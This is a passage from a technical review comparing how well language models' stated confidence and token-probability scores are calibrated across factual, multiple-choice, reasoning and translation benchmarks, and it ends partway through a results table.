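The labels still carried information, since only 9% of Llama-2's "uncertain" answers were right, compared with 34% of its "certain" ones. A researcher with labelled questions could read "certain" as 34% and "uncertain" as 9%, which would bring the ECE close to zero on similar questions. This is much like what Tian and colleagues did in part of their 2023 study, where they used labelled questions to fit values to likelihood phrases but not to adjust token probabilities. Ni and colleagues used labelled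 questions only on the token side, so much of the 27-point gap for Llama-2 comes from that adjustment.

Ni and colleagues also report each score's Spearman rank correlation ($\rho$) with correctness, which is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold. On Natural Questions, the token score had the higher correlation for Llama-2 (0.31 against 0.22), GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (0.34 against 0.22) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.35 against 0.19), but the lower correlation for Mistral (0.23 against 0.28).

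These correlations are still hard to compare, because a continuous score and a two-way label have different maximum values. Both convert to AUROC. For a continuous score without ties and a model with accuracy $a$, the conversion is:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,a(1-a)}}$$

Llama-2 labelled 94% of its right answers and 76% of its wrong ones "certain", which gives an AUROC of 0.59. For a two-way label like this, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between these two percentages.

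Without the threshold, the token score has an AUROC of about 0.70 on Natural Questions for Llama-2 and both OpenAI models, while their stated labels range from 0.57 to 0.59. For Mistral, the two are about equal, at 0.65 and 0.66. On Parent and Child, the token score is higher in all four comparisons, ranging from 0.76 to 0.86 against 0.58 to 0.80 for the stated labels. The token score's advantage therefore remains for most of the models when the threshold is removed. Part of this advantage is still due to the format, since a label with two values leaves most pairs of answers tied, and a percentage might have separated them better.

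Ni and colleagues conclude that both scores work better on less common facts, because alignment was higher on Child than on Parent. Alignment is weak evidence for this, since the constant label also scores much higher on Child. AUROC does support the conclusion, particularly for the stated labels, where it rises from about 0.6 on Parent to 0.8 on Child. The models seem to have been better at detecting that they could not name an obscure person's child than at detecting a mistake about a celebrity's parent.

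The two scores were also weakly correlated on individual answers, with rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.38 across models and datasets. Sorting the answers into ten groups by token score and averaging within each group raised the correlation on Natural Questions to between 0.75 and 0.95. The stated label therefore followed the token score on average, but with a lot of noise on individual answers.

### Ranking answers by confidence

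Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, used a full percentage scale for stated confidence and removed the need for a threshold. They wanted to compare scores with different ranges, such as a percentage and a log-likelihood that can take any negative value. Their measure, rank-calibration error, captures only whether answers with higher confidence are better on average.

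To compute it, they sort the answers by confidence into $B$ bins of equal size. For each bin $b$, they find the share of other bins with equal or higher average confidence, $r_{\text{conf}}(b)$, and the share with equal or higher average correctness, $r_{\text{corr}}(b)$. The error is the average gap between the two:

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\,r_{\text{corr}}(b) - r_{\text{conf}}(b)\,\bigr|$$

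The error is zero if ranking the bins by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. A random order gives an error of about 0.33, and a completely reversed order gives about 0.5. The error is also about 0.5 if every answer has the same confidence, because $r_{\text{conf}}(b)$ is then 1 for every bin.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the token score was the likelihood of the whole answer, without length normalization. This score had a much lower rank-calibration error than stated confidence on short factual questions from TriviaQA (0.038 against 0.181) and Natural Questions (0.034 against 0.487). Its error was also lower on questions about a passage in the prompt (0.037 against 0.168) and on writing titles for COVID-19 papers (0.056 against 0.289).

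These figures measure correctness by word overlap with the reference answer. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other automatic measures of correctness, and the token score did better than stated confidence in all 16 combinations of dataset and measure. Its smallest lead, 0.146 against 0.194, was on TriviaQA with a measure that also takes word order into account.

The result on Natural Questions is so close to 0.5 that GPT-3.5 probably gave nearly every answer almost the same percentage. This may be partly because the researchers asked for a confidence from 0 to 100% in a separate prompt containing the question and the model's answer, which they say they did not try to optimize. GPT-3.5's one-guess confidences were also worse calibrated when Tian and colleagues asked for them in a second turn. Adding 20 points to every percentage would leave an order-based measure unchanged,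 so it cannot directly confirm or contradict Tian and colleagues' calibration results.

Huang and colleagues also show that grading can change which confidence score looks best. Computing AUROC requires marking each answer right or wrong, so researchers who grade by word overlap have to choose a minimum overlap for a right answer. With the same GPT-3.5 answers and confidences on TriviaQA, the likelihood of the answer looked worse than the other scores when the minimum was below 0.2 and better than them when it was above 0.8.

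They report no stated-confidence results for Llama-2, but they compare the likelihoods of the 7-billion-parameter base model and its chat version. Tuning does not seem to have harmed how well the likelihoods rank answers. The rank-calibration error was lower for the chat model than for the base model on TriviaQA (0.024 versus 0.206) and on the passage questions (0.052 versus 0.187), and similar on Natural Questions (0.167 versus 0.147). One possible reason is that a base model often keeps writing after it has answered, which would add noise to the likelihood of the whole text. Whatever the reason, the damage that other researchers found in chat models' token probabilities does not necessarily extend to how those probabilities rank answers.

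### Models from 2024 and 2025

The models in these studies date from 2023. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from late 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Mistral Large and several sizes of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. They used 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets: TriviaQA and SciQ, which were also in the 2023 study, plus Natural Questions and PopQA.

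They compared five kinds of confidence: length-normalized likelihood, the same score after Platt scaling, stated confidence, P(True) (the probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer), and the output of a separately trained classifier. Platt scaling resembles temperature scaling but fits two parameters, rather than one, on labelled answers.

Averaged over the nine models, P(True) had the highest AUROC, and the Platt-scaled likelihood was among the top two methods on both AUROC and the Brier score. Platt scaling normally preserves the order of the answers, so the unscaled likelihood should have had about the same AUROC. This implies that the token likelihood separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The Brier result is less informative about the two original scores, because the researchers did not rescale stated confidence.

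Xia and colleagues mainly studied how confidence responds to changes in wording. They wrote seven versions of the request for a stated confidence, using different numerical scales, verbal scales, and terms such as "certainty" and "probability". For the other methods, they wrote ten versions of the instruction to answer the question. Stated confidence varied more than any other score. For one GPT-4o answer about a children's television series, stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, while the length-normalized likelihood stayed between 0.80 and 1.00.

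Stated confidence also varied too little between different answers to the same question. When asked for the genre of the American sitcom *Amen*, Mistral gave several wrong answers, including drama, rap and reggae, and stated a confidence of at least 0.85 for each. Across all the models, only P(True) and length-normalized likelihood distinguished between such answers better than random numbers did.

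The likelihood had its own weakness, which was that it changed with punctuation and other edits that don't affect meaning. On a question whose reference answer was the ovary, GPT-4o's answer "Ovary" and a reworded version of it got quite different likelihoods, but both got a stated confidence of 0.90. So although stated confidence depends more than likelihood on how the researcher words the request, it is less affected by how the model words its answer.

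### Reasoning tasks and repeated samples

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) worked at the same time as Tian and colleagues but reached a less favorable view of stated confidence. Their paper, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, used harder tasks of a different kind: arithmetic word problems, date calculations, object counting, commonsense questions, and questions on law and business ethics. None tested short free-text factual recall.

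When simply asked for an answer and a confidence, models mostly gave figures from 80% to 100%, usually in multiples of five. Over eight datasets, GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.377 and an AUROC of 0.551, while GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's percentages were within a few points of its accuracy on TriviaQA, so its good calibration on trivia did not carry over to these tasks.

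The researchers compared stated confidence with token probabilities only for GPT-3, which is older than the chat models in the 2023 study. They tried three token scores: the probability of the whole output, that probability normalized for length, and the probability of the final answer's tokens alone. The table shows their results averaged over five datasets. With one prompt, GPT-3 listed several guesses with probabilities, and with the other it reasoned before answering.

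| Score on GPT-3 | ECE, several guesses | AUROC, several guesses | AUROC, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.519 | 0.542 | 0.503 |
| Probability of whole output | 0.224 | 0.603 | 0.554 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.549 | 0.605 | 0.556 |
| Probability of answer tokens | 0.426 | 0.625 | 0.554 |

All three token scores had a higher average AUROC than stated confidence with both prompts. Xiong and colleagues call the gap narrow, and even the best token score was not very useful for finding mistakes. The ECE results were less consistent. Length-normalized likelihood had a slightly higher error than stated confidence, while the probability of the whole output had less than half as much.

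That low error is misleading. The probability of a long output is close to zero, so it looks well calibrated when nearly every answer is wrong, and with the several-guesses prompt GPT-3 was right on only 12% of the arithmetic problems and 16% of the date problems. When GPT-3 reasoned first, its accuracy on four of the five datasets ranged from 45% to 68%, and the ECE of the whole-output probability matched the accuracy almost exactly because that probability was near zero for every answer. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy was 52.31% and the ECE was 52.30%.

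For GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among five samples, which is close to the sampled frequency that Tian and colleagues used. The model reasoned before answering for both measures. Averaged over five datasets, agreement had a lower ECE (0.187 against 0.250) and a higher AUROC (0.730 against 0.564). The largest difference was on arithmetic word problems, where AUROC was 0.927 for agreement and 0.548 for stated confidence. Without that dataset, agreement still had the higher average AUROC, 0.68 against 0.56.

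This is the opposite of the 2023 result, and the type of question is a likely reason. When a model works through an arithmetic problem five times, a slip in one attempt usually leads to a different answer, so disagreement reveals the error. But a model that has learned a false fact can repeat it in every sample, so the samples agree on a wrong answer.

The prompt mattered here too. When GPT-3.5 listed several guesses without reasoning, its stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.178, slightly lower than the ECE for agreement, but its AUROC was also lower, at 0.652. An appendix table in the same paper gives an ECE of 0.246 for what appears to be the same method, so the ECE comparison is uncertain. The comparison also involves different answers, because GPT-3.5 solved only 23% of the arithmetic problems with this prompt, compared with 80% when it reasoned first.

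Stated confidence was still useful when combined with agreement among samples. When the researchers weighted each of the five samples by its stated confidence instead of counting them equally, the average ECE fell from 0.187 to 0.148, and the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.730 to 0.745. Simple agreement among only five samples can take very few values, and weighting by stated confidence adds values in between.

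### Borrowing another model's probabilities

In November 2023, researchers could not obtain token probabilities for GPT-4 or Claude. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) therefore pairs GPT-4's answers with confidence scores from Llama-2-70B, a base model whose token probabilities are public. All 12 of its datasets are multiple choice, so the study is only indirect evidence about free-text questions.

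Llama-2 answered each question itself, and the probability it gave its own choice served as the confidence in GPT-4's answer, even when the two models chose differently. This score therefore mainly measures how hard a question is, and it works to the extent that the same questions are difficult for both models.

The researchers' main measure was essentially the AUC that Tian and colleagues used, which depends on accuracy as well as on how the confidences rank the answers. GPT-4's stated confidence scored 0.805 on average, and Llama-2's probability scored 0.821 and was higher on nine of the 12 datasets. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.657 for Llama-2's probability. For GPT-4 at least, Llama-2's probability was about as good as stated confidence, but not clearly better.

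Combining GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama-2's probability worked better than using either alone. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the questions and used only eight different values, while Llama-2's probabilities took 1,456 values. Shrivastava and colleagues added 0.1% of Llama-2's probability to GPT-4's stated confidence, enough to order the tied answers without otherwise changing the ranking. This raised the AUC to 0.830 and the AUROC to 0.692, most of the gain they got from the best mixture of the two scores. Much of the weakness of stated confidence was therefore that it gave so many answers the same score.

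A model's own probabilities had a larger advantage over stated confidence where the researchers could access them. For Llama-2-70B, the AUROC was 0.738 for the probability of the chosen option and 0.548 for stated confidence. For text-davinci-003, an instruction-following OpenAI model, the figures were 0.717 and 0.504. The researchers found little difference between 24 prompts for stated confidence, so poor wording is unlikely to explain these gaps.

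### Differences in design

The table lists the choices that separate these studies from the 2023 one.

| Study | Token side | Stated side | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Share of ten samples | Probability or likelihood phrase, usually in the same reply as the answer | ECE, Brier score, AUC |
| Ni and colleagues | Length-normalized likelihood | "Certain" or "uncertain" in the same reply | Agreement between label and outcome |
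| Huang and colleagues | Likelihood of the whole answer | Percentage in a separate prompt | Rank-calibration error |
| Xia and colleagues | Length-normalized likelihood | Number or phrase in a separate prompt | AUROC, Brier score, stability under rewording |
| Xiong and colleagues | Three token probabilities, or share of five samples | Percentage in the same reply | ECE, AUROC |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Probability of the chosen option | Number in the same reply | AUC, AUROC |

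The choice of model explains little of the disagreement between studies. Tian et al., Ni et al. and Huang et al. all tested GPT-3.5, though in different versions. Stated confidence did better than token probability in Tian et al. but worse in the other two studies.

The choice of measure explains more of the difference between results. Most of the later results concern how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. If a model states 90% confidence for half its answers, those answers can't be ranked against each other, even if about 90% of them are correct. Stated confidence can therefore have a lower calibration error and still be worse at picking out mistakes. For example, in Xiong and colleagues' GPT-3 results with several guesses, stated confidence had a slightly lower average ECE than length-normalized likelihood (0.519 against 0.549) but also a lower AUROC (0.542 against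 0.605).

The token score also differed between studies. Tian and colleagues did not test the likelihood of a single answer, so the better results for likelihood on factual questions do not contradict their result for sampled frequency. Xiong and colleagues tested agreement among samples, but on reasoning tasks. A direct test would be to ask a chat model for one answer and one percentage in the same reply, and read the likelihood of that answer. The ECE of the percentage and the likelihood could then be compared before and after adjusting both with the same labelled data. None of these five studies reports that comparison for short factual questions.

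## Does it hold on multiple-choice questions?

When a chat model answers by choosing a letter, the probability of that letter is usually better calibrated than the percentage the model states, and usually better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues tested only free-text answers in 2023, so the multiple-choice results limit where their finding applies but don't contradict it. The evidence is more mixed when the model explains itself before choosing and the token score covers the whole explanation.

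### Why the format helps the token score

In free text, the wordings "Rembrandt" and "Rembrandt van Rijn" divide the probability between them. When Rembrandt is option B, the model can answer with the single token "B", so the researcher doesn't have to group wordings or correct for length. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) point out in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that the probability then belongs to the token that makes the choice.

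Researchers usually ignore every token except the letters. They take the probability $p_k$ of the most probable letter and divide it by the total for all the letters:

$$c = \frac{\max_k p_k}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p_j}$$

Suppose a chat model is asked who painted *The Night Watch*, with four options. It gives a probability of 0.30 to B, 0.10 to the other three letters together, and 0.60 to words such as "The" or "Sure" that would open a longer reply. The letters total 0.40, so the confidence in B is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Dividing by the total removes uncertainty about how to begin the reply, which is unrelated to who painted the picture. It also makes the four confidences add up to 1, so the model cannot be 90% confident in two options at once, as it can be when it states percentages.

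### Letters, samples, phrases and percentages

Terranova and colleagues compared several kinds of confidence on multiple-choice questions from a translated version of MMLU, in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. They tested 23 open models, both base and instruction-tuned, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models came from the Qwen3.5, Aya Expanse, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and EuroLLM families.

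Option-letter probability had the lowest calibration error, with an average ECE of 0.11, and best separated right answers from wrong ones. Sampled frequency, based on ten answers to each question, came second for calibration, followed by likelihood phrases and then stated percentages. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had instead found percentages better calibrated than sampled frequency.

The percentages tended to be multiples of five, and they were not always too high. Some were below 25%, which makes little sense for a model's preferred answer among four options, since a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. The prompt asked for a letter and a percentage without an explanation, so the models could not reason in writing before choosing a number.

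To turn phrases into probabilities, the researchers asked native speakers for the lowest and highest chance that each of 560 sample answers seemed to express. They fitted a probability distribution to each set of replies and gave new phrases the values of the most similar samples. Interpretations varied by language. Italian and Hindi speakers, for example, gave higher values to phrases meant to express low certainty, while Japanese speakers gave lower values to phrases meant to express high certainty.

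The advantage of the letter probabilities depended partly on the prompt. When the researchers showed the models five examples of answers with likelihood phrases and asked for the same format, the average ECE of the letter probabilities rose from 0.11 to 0.28. The models wrote the letter before the phrase, so the increase came from the instructions and examples, not from the confidence they stated.

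Terranova and colleagues then removed the answer options and had five tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters answer in free text. They compared likelihood phrases with the average probability of the answer's tokens, but left out stated percentages.

| Score, free-text answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.537 | 0.489 | 0.554 | 0.277 |
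| Likelihood phrase | 0.490 | 0.405 | 0.564 | 0.251 |

The phrases did slightly better, but with an AUROC of 0.55 or 0.56, both scores were little better than chance, and the models got only about a quarter of the answers right. Some MMLU questions make little sense without their options. One in the study's prompts is "Which of the following is true for all bases?", which has many correct answers if no options follow. Still, the check supports the explanation for the letters' success, since the token score no longer did better once the answer could take more than one form.

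Instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of option-letter probability and sampled frequency while making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It improved the calibration of phrases and percentages, which the researchers attribute to the tuned models' ability to follow instructions and produce the requested format. Tuning therefore moved the scores in the direction the 2023 study would suggest, but not far enough to put stated percentages ahead.

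### Asking about every option

The stated percentages look much worse in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). The study used MMLU in English and six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each in a base and a tuned version. The table shows the ECE of each base model and of its tuned version, which the researchers prompted in the chat format that ordinary users see.

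| Model | Option letter, base | Option letter, tuned | P(True), base | P(True), tuned | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.404 | 0.676 |
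| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.456 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.521 | 0.677 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.220 | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.393 | 0.608 |

The option-letter columns show that tuning harms the calibration of the letter probabilities, raising average ECE from 0.062 to 0.220. Without the chat format, the tuned models still had an average ECE of 0.193, so most of the rise comes from the tuning itself and only a little from the format.

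The difference between 0.220 and 0.608 doesn't show that stated percentages are almost three times as bad, because the two figures were measured differently. For P(True) and the stated percentages, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked how confident the model was in it. Exactly one option in four is right, so the accuracy of the rated answers is always 25%. If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, its ECE is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. If the same model gets 70% of the questions right and gives a percentage only for its chosen answer, its ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

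The tuned models did give high confidence to several incompatible options. Averaged over the models, their confidences in a question's four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. A total of 315% means an average of 79% per option, when the average should be 25%. Letter probabilities can't have this error because they always add up to 100%.

The option-letter figures also seem to cover only the chosen answer, although the paper describes them as covering all four. The tuned Gemma 3 4B has a reported Brier score of 0.416 and got 58% of the questions right. The squared errors over the four options add up to at most 1 for a question the model gets right and 2 for one it gets wrong, so the average per option could be at most (0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 2) / 4 = 0.36, which is below the reported score. The model's ECE of 0.421 is also almost exactly its error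 rate of 0.419, as it would be if the model were almost fully confident in every letter it chose. The option-letter columns therefore measure calibration on mostly correct answers, whereas most of the answers behind the other columns are wrong.

P(True) and the stated percentage can still be compared fairly, because the models rated the same four options for both. P(True) had the lower ECE in all 12 cases in the table. Tian and colleagues had found the opposite for GPT-3.5 on free-text questions, but they had to estimate P(True) by sampling, and their percentages came from the same reply as the answer. Here, the percentages came from a separate request. The researchers also scored every whole number from 0 to 100 as a possible reply, adjusted the scores for the model's general preference for certain numbers, and took the number with the highest score, rather than letting the model write freely.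 Percentages from an ordinary chat might be different.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when it appears to be the model's own. In one version of the prompt, the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, and the user then asked how confident the model was in "your answer". In the other, the same answer appeared in the user's message, which asked about "the answer".

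The tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. On MMLU, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average, confidence phrases 27, and P(True) 16. Moving the answer to the user's message also improved calibration, lowering the average ECE of stated percentages from 0.608 to 0.429, that of phrases from 0.501 to 0.240, and that of P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190. The researchers call this an ownership bias and recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

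The drop in ECE does not show that the models judged the answers better. When three quarters of the answers are wrong, anything that lowers confidence in every answer also lowers the ECE. The researchers' plots of individual ratings show no clear separation between right and wrong answers. On MMLU, the researchers also inserted each of the four options into the assistant's turn, so most of the answers there were not ones the model would have chosen.

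However, the effect does not depend on that design. It also appeared when the researchers showed a single answer per question. The ECE of stated percentages was higher for the model's "own" answers by 0.080 on mathematical word problems, 0.063 on TruthfulQA and 0.148 on MMLU without options. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also stated percentages 11 points higher for its "own" answers, with an ECE 0.087 higher.

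This may help explain why Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's percentages were less well calibrated when they asked for them in a second turn, after the model had given one answer. It fits less well with their finding that the second turn did little harm to calibration when the model had given two answers. A model that has given two answers may be less likely to treat either as its own, but no one has tested that.

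### Rating only the chosen answer

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, made the comparison missing from the MMLU tables above. They took the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer and used its share of the total likelihood as the token score. They then asked the model for the probability that this answer was correct. Both scores therefore apply to the same answers, so answer accuracy is the same for both.

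They tested base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MMLU, grade-school science questions (ARC-Easy) and commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA). The table shows the ECE.

| Model | Dataset | Token score, base | Stated, base | Token score, tuned | Stated, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.069 | 0.353 | 0.113 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.044 | 0.408 | 0.213 | 0.298 |
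| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.016 | 0.591 | 0.127 | 0.470 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.084 | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.119 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.012 | 0.366 | 0.223 | 0.354 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.051 | 0.249 | 0.152 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.005 | 0.166 | 0.059 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.077 | 0.240 | 0.115 | 0.159 |
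| Average | | 0.049 | 0.312 | 0.132 | 0.247 |

The token score had the lower error in 17 of the 18 comparisons and tied in the other. Tuning narrowed the average gap from 0.26 to 0.12, mostly by increasing the token score's error, which rose in all nine cases. The error of the stated confidence fell in six cases and rose in three.

Stated confidence was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The tuned Llama model gave an average confidence of 92% on MMLU but got 68% right. The tuned Qwen model gave an average of 39% on CommonsenseQA but got 82.5% right. These were small models, and the researchers asked for the confidence in a separate step, which may have put stated confidence at a disadvantage.

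*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) avoided the separate step by following Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks the model for an answer and a confidence together. Grimbly tested seven tuned models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 500 MMLU questions, in English and in professional translations into 16 African languages. Grimbly used a different prompt to get the option-letter probability, so a model sometimes gave different answers to the two prompts.

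In English, the two scores had essentially the same ECE, but the letter probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.71. In the African languages, stated confidence was worse on both measures, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429 and an AUROC of 0.54 against 0.60. It also had the higher calibration error on the 73% of African-language questions where the two prompts led to the same choice. Grimbly notes that the advantage Tian and colleagues found does not appear.

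The English result, the closest multiple-choice counterpart to the 2023 experiment, is a tie on calibration. The models were about half as accurate on the African-language questions as on the English ones. On a second task, judging how two sentences relate, stated confidence had only slightly more calibration error than the letter probabilities. When Grimbly used labelled answers to rescale the confidences separately for each model and language, the ECE in the African languages fell to about 0.05 for the letter probabilities and 0.04 for stated confidence. The difference in calibration was therefore easy to remove, but even after rescaling, stated confidence was about as bad as chance at picking out mistakes.

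These results and those of Proskurina and colleagues help explain why studies disagree about the effect of tuning. Stated percentages got worse after tuning in all six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. They improved in Terranova and colleagues' study, and more often than not in Proskurina and colleagues', but both of those studies had the model rate only the answer it had chosen. A tuned model that gives almost every answer 90% can look better than its base version when it rates only its chosen answers, which are mostly right, and much worse when it rates every option, since most options are wrong.

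### When an explanation comes before the letter

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. They conclude that confidence expressed in words does better than both token probability and stated numbers, by roughly 10% on ECE and on AUROC. This seems to contradict the studies above, but the scores are different.

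Each model wrote a short step-by-step explanation, then an answer letter, then a confidence from 0 to 100. The token score was the length-normalized likelihood of the whole response, not the probability of the letter, so the letter hardly affects it. Suppose a response has 60 tokens, and the 59 other than the letter have a typical probability of 0.90. The score is 0.90 if the letter's probability is 0.99, and 0.89 if it is only 0.50. Because the token score mostly reflects how predictable the explanation's wording is, it has all the problems of free text even though the questions are multiple choice.

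The prompt told the models to hedge if they were uncertain. The winning score was a rating by a separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, of how certain each response sounded with the number removed, rather than a phrase chosen from a list. Small models often did not follow the instructions, and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give those responses low confidence. Many of them were wrong, so the score separated right from wrong answers well even though the small models had not expressed any doubt. The researchers also dropped 17% of responses on average because they could not extract an answer or a confidence.

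Results comparing the stated number with the token score are mixed. Among the 13 GPT, Gemini and Grok models with available token probabilities, the token score had the lower ECE for 10, but the stated number had the higher AUROC for 11. For GPT-4.1, the token score had an ECE of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.684, while the stated number had an ECE of 0.176 and an AUROC of 0.748. Grimbly found the opposite AUROC ranking in English, where the token score was higher and the two scores tied on ECE. The likelihood of a long explanation can be close to a model's accuracy on average and still be a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

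The six Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues tested before and after post-training come closest to the 2023 result. The table shows the ECE.

| Model | Token score, base | Stated number, base | Token score, tuned | Stated number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.324 | 0.403 | 0.418 | 0.370 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.310 | 0.359 | 0.363 | 0.320 |
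| Qwen3 14B | 0.270 | 0.335 | 0.292 | 0.266 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.253 | 0.324 | 0.269 | 0.264 |

Before post-training, the token score had the lower error in every model. Afterwards, the stated number had the lower error in five of the six, though by only 0.005 in the largest. According to the paper's text, post-training improved the calibration of all the scores, but in these figures the token score got worse in all six models and the stated number got better. The reversal is not general, since the token score had the lower error in all four tuned Qwen2.5 models and in the tuned Qwen3 32B.

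For seven tuned Qwen3 models, the researchers also measured sampled frequency from repeated responses, each with its own explanation. Its ECE was lower than that of the stated number for all seven, for example 0.101 against 0.228 for the 32-billion-parameter model. So on multiple-choice questions, the token score that was less well calibrated than stated confidence in 2023 is better calibrated than stated numbers, both when responses include an explanation and, in Terranova and colleagues' study, when they don't.

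### Whether the two scores agree

A model's stated confidence could be a noisy report of the probability it gives the answer letter, or a separate judgement about the answer. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely stated confidence and token probability agree on five multiple-choice datasets covering science, commonsense and riddles. They recorded the normalized probability of the chosen letter, then showed the model the question, the options and its answer, and asked it to pick one of six ratings from "very certain" to "very uncertain". The prompt attributed the answer to "a language model" to reduce any bias the model might have towards its own work.

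GPT-4 had the strongest agreement, with an average rank correlation of 0.42, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. The average was 0.33 for text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, and 0.16 for text-davinci-002, its predecessor without RLHF. It was close to zero for the original GPT-3 and two small open models. The small models often failed to pick a rating, so their figures are weak evidence about confidence. GPT-4 mostly used the top two ratings, which left many answers tied and limited how high its correlation could be.

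In a test on text-davinci-003, attributing the answer to another model raised the correlation on two datasets and lowered it on three. Correlation cannot show which score is better calibrated.

Some of the disagreements suggest that the two scores measure different things. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "school" with a letter probability of 0.99 but rated the answer "not certain". Both scores are reasonable, because "school" is clearly the best option but no one could know from the question where the friends met. In other cases the stated rating was higher. Asked where one would be concerned about finding a cavity, GPT-4 chose "teeth" with a probability of 0.69 and rated the answer "very certain". The letter probability measures how far one option stands out from the others, while the rating can also reflect whether the answer is true. This difference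 is mostly hidden on exam questions with one correct option, which is another reason that good calibration of letter probabilities may not carry over to questions without a list of options.

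## Does it hold for reasoning, specialist tasks and newer reasoning models?

Tian and colleagues limited their 2023 conclusion to factual recall and left open whether it would extend to reasoning. Later comparisons show no general advantage for stated confidence outside recall. In translation, which measure works better depends on the model. In long scientific answers, stated confidence and the token-based scores both fail. When a model reasons at length before answering, stated confidence usually does worse than the likelihood of the whole response, though it sometimes does better than the likelihood of the final answer alone. Sampled frequency, which is how often the model gives the same answer across repeated samples, mostly did worse than stated confidence in 2023 but now does clearly better.

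### Machine translation

Most sentences have several good translations, so competing wordings can lower the token probability of a correct one. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether stated confidence avoids this problem. The researchers used translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian by two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. Human annotators had already marked the errors, and the researchers counted every token inside a marked error as wrong.

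They used two token scores. One was the probability of the token the model chose. The other was entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over its whole vocabulary $V$:

$$H = -\sum_{j \in V} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Suppose the chosen word has a probability of 0.5. If a single synonym has the other 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If 32 unrelated words share it equally, the entropy is 3.5 bits. Entropy therefore distinguishes a choice between two synonyms from uncertainty across many unrelated words, while the probability of the chosen word does not.

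For stated confidence, the models either listed the uncertain parts of the translation or rated each word or token with a number or one of six phrases. They did this in separate prompts that did not identify the translation as their own. The table gives averages over the five languages. F1 measures how well a score finds errors by combining the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that it flags. A higher F1 is better.

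| Score | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3-70B |
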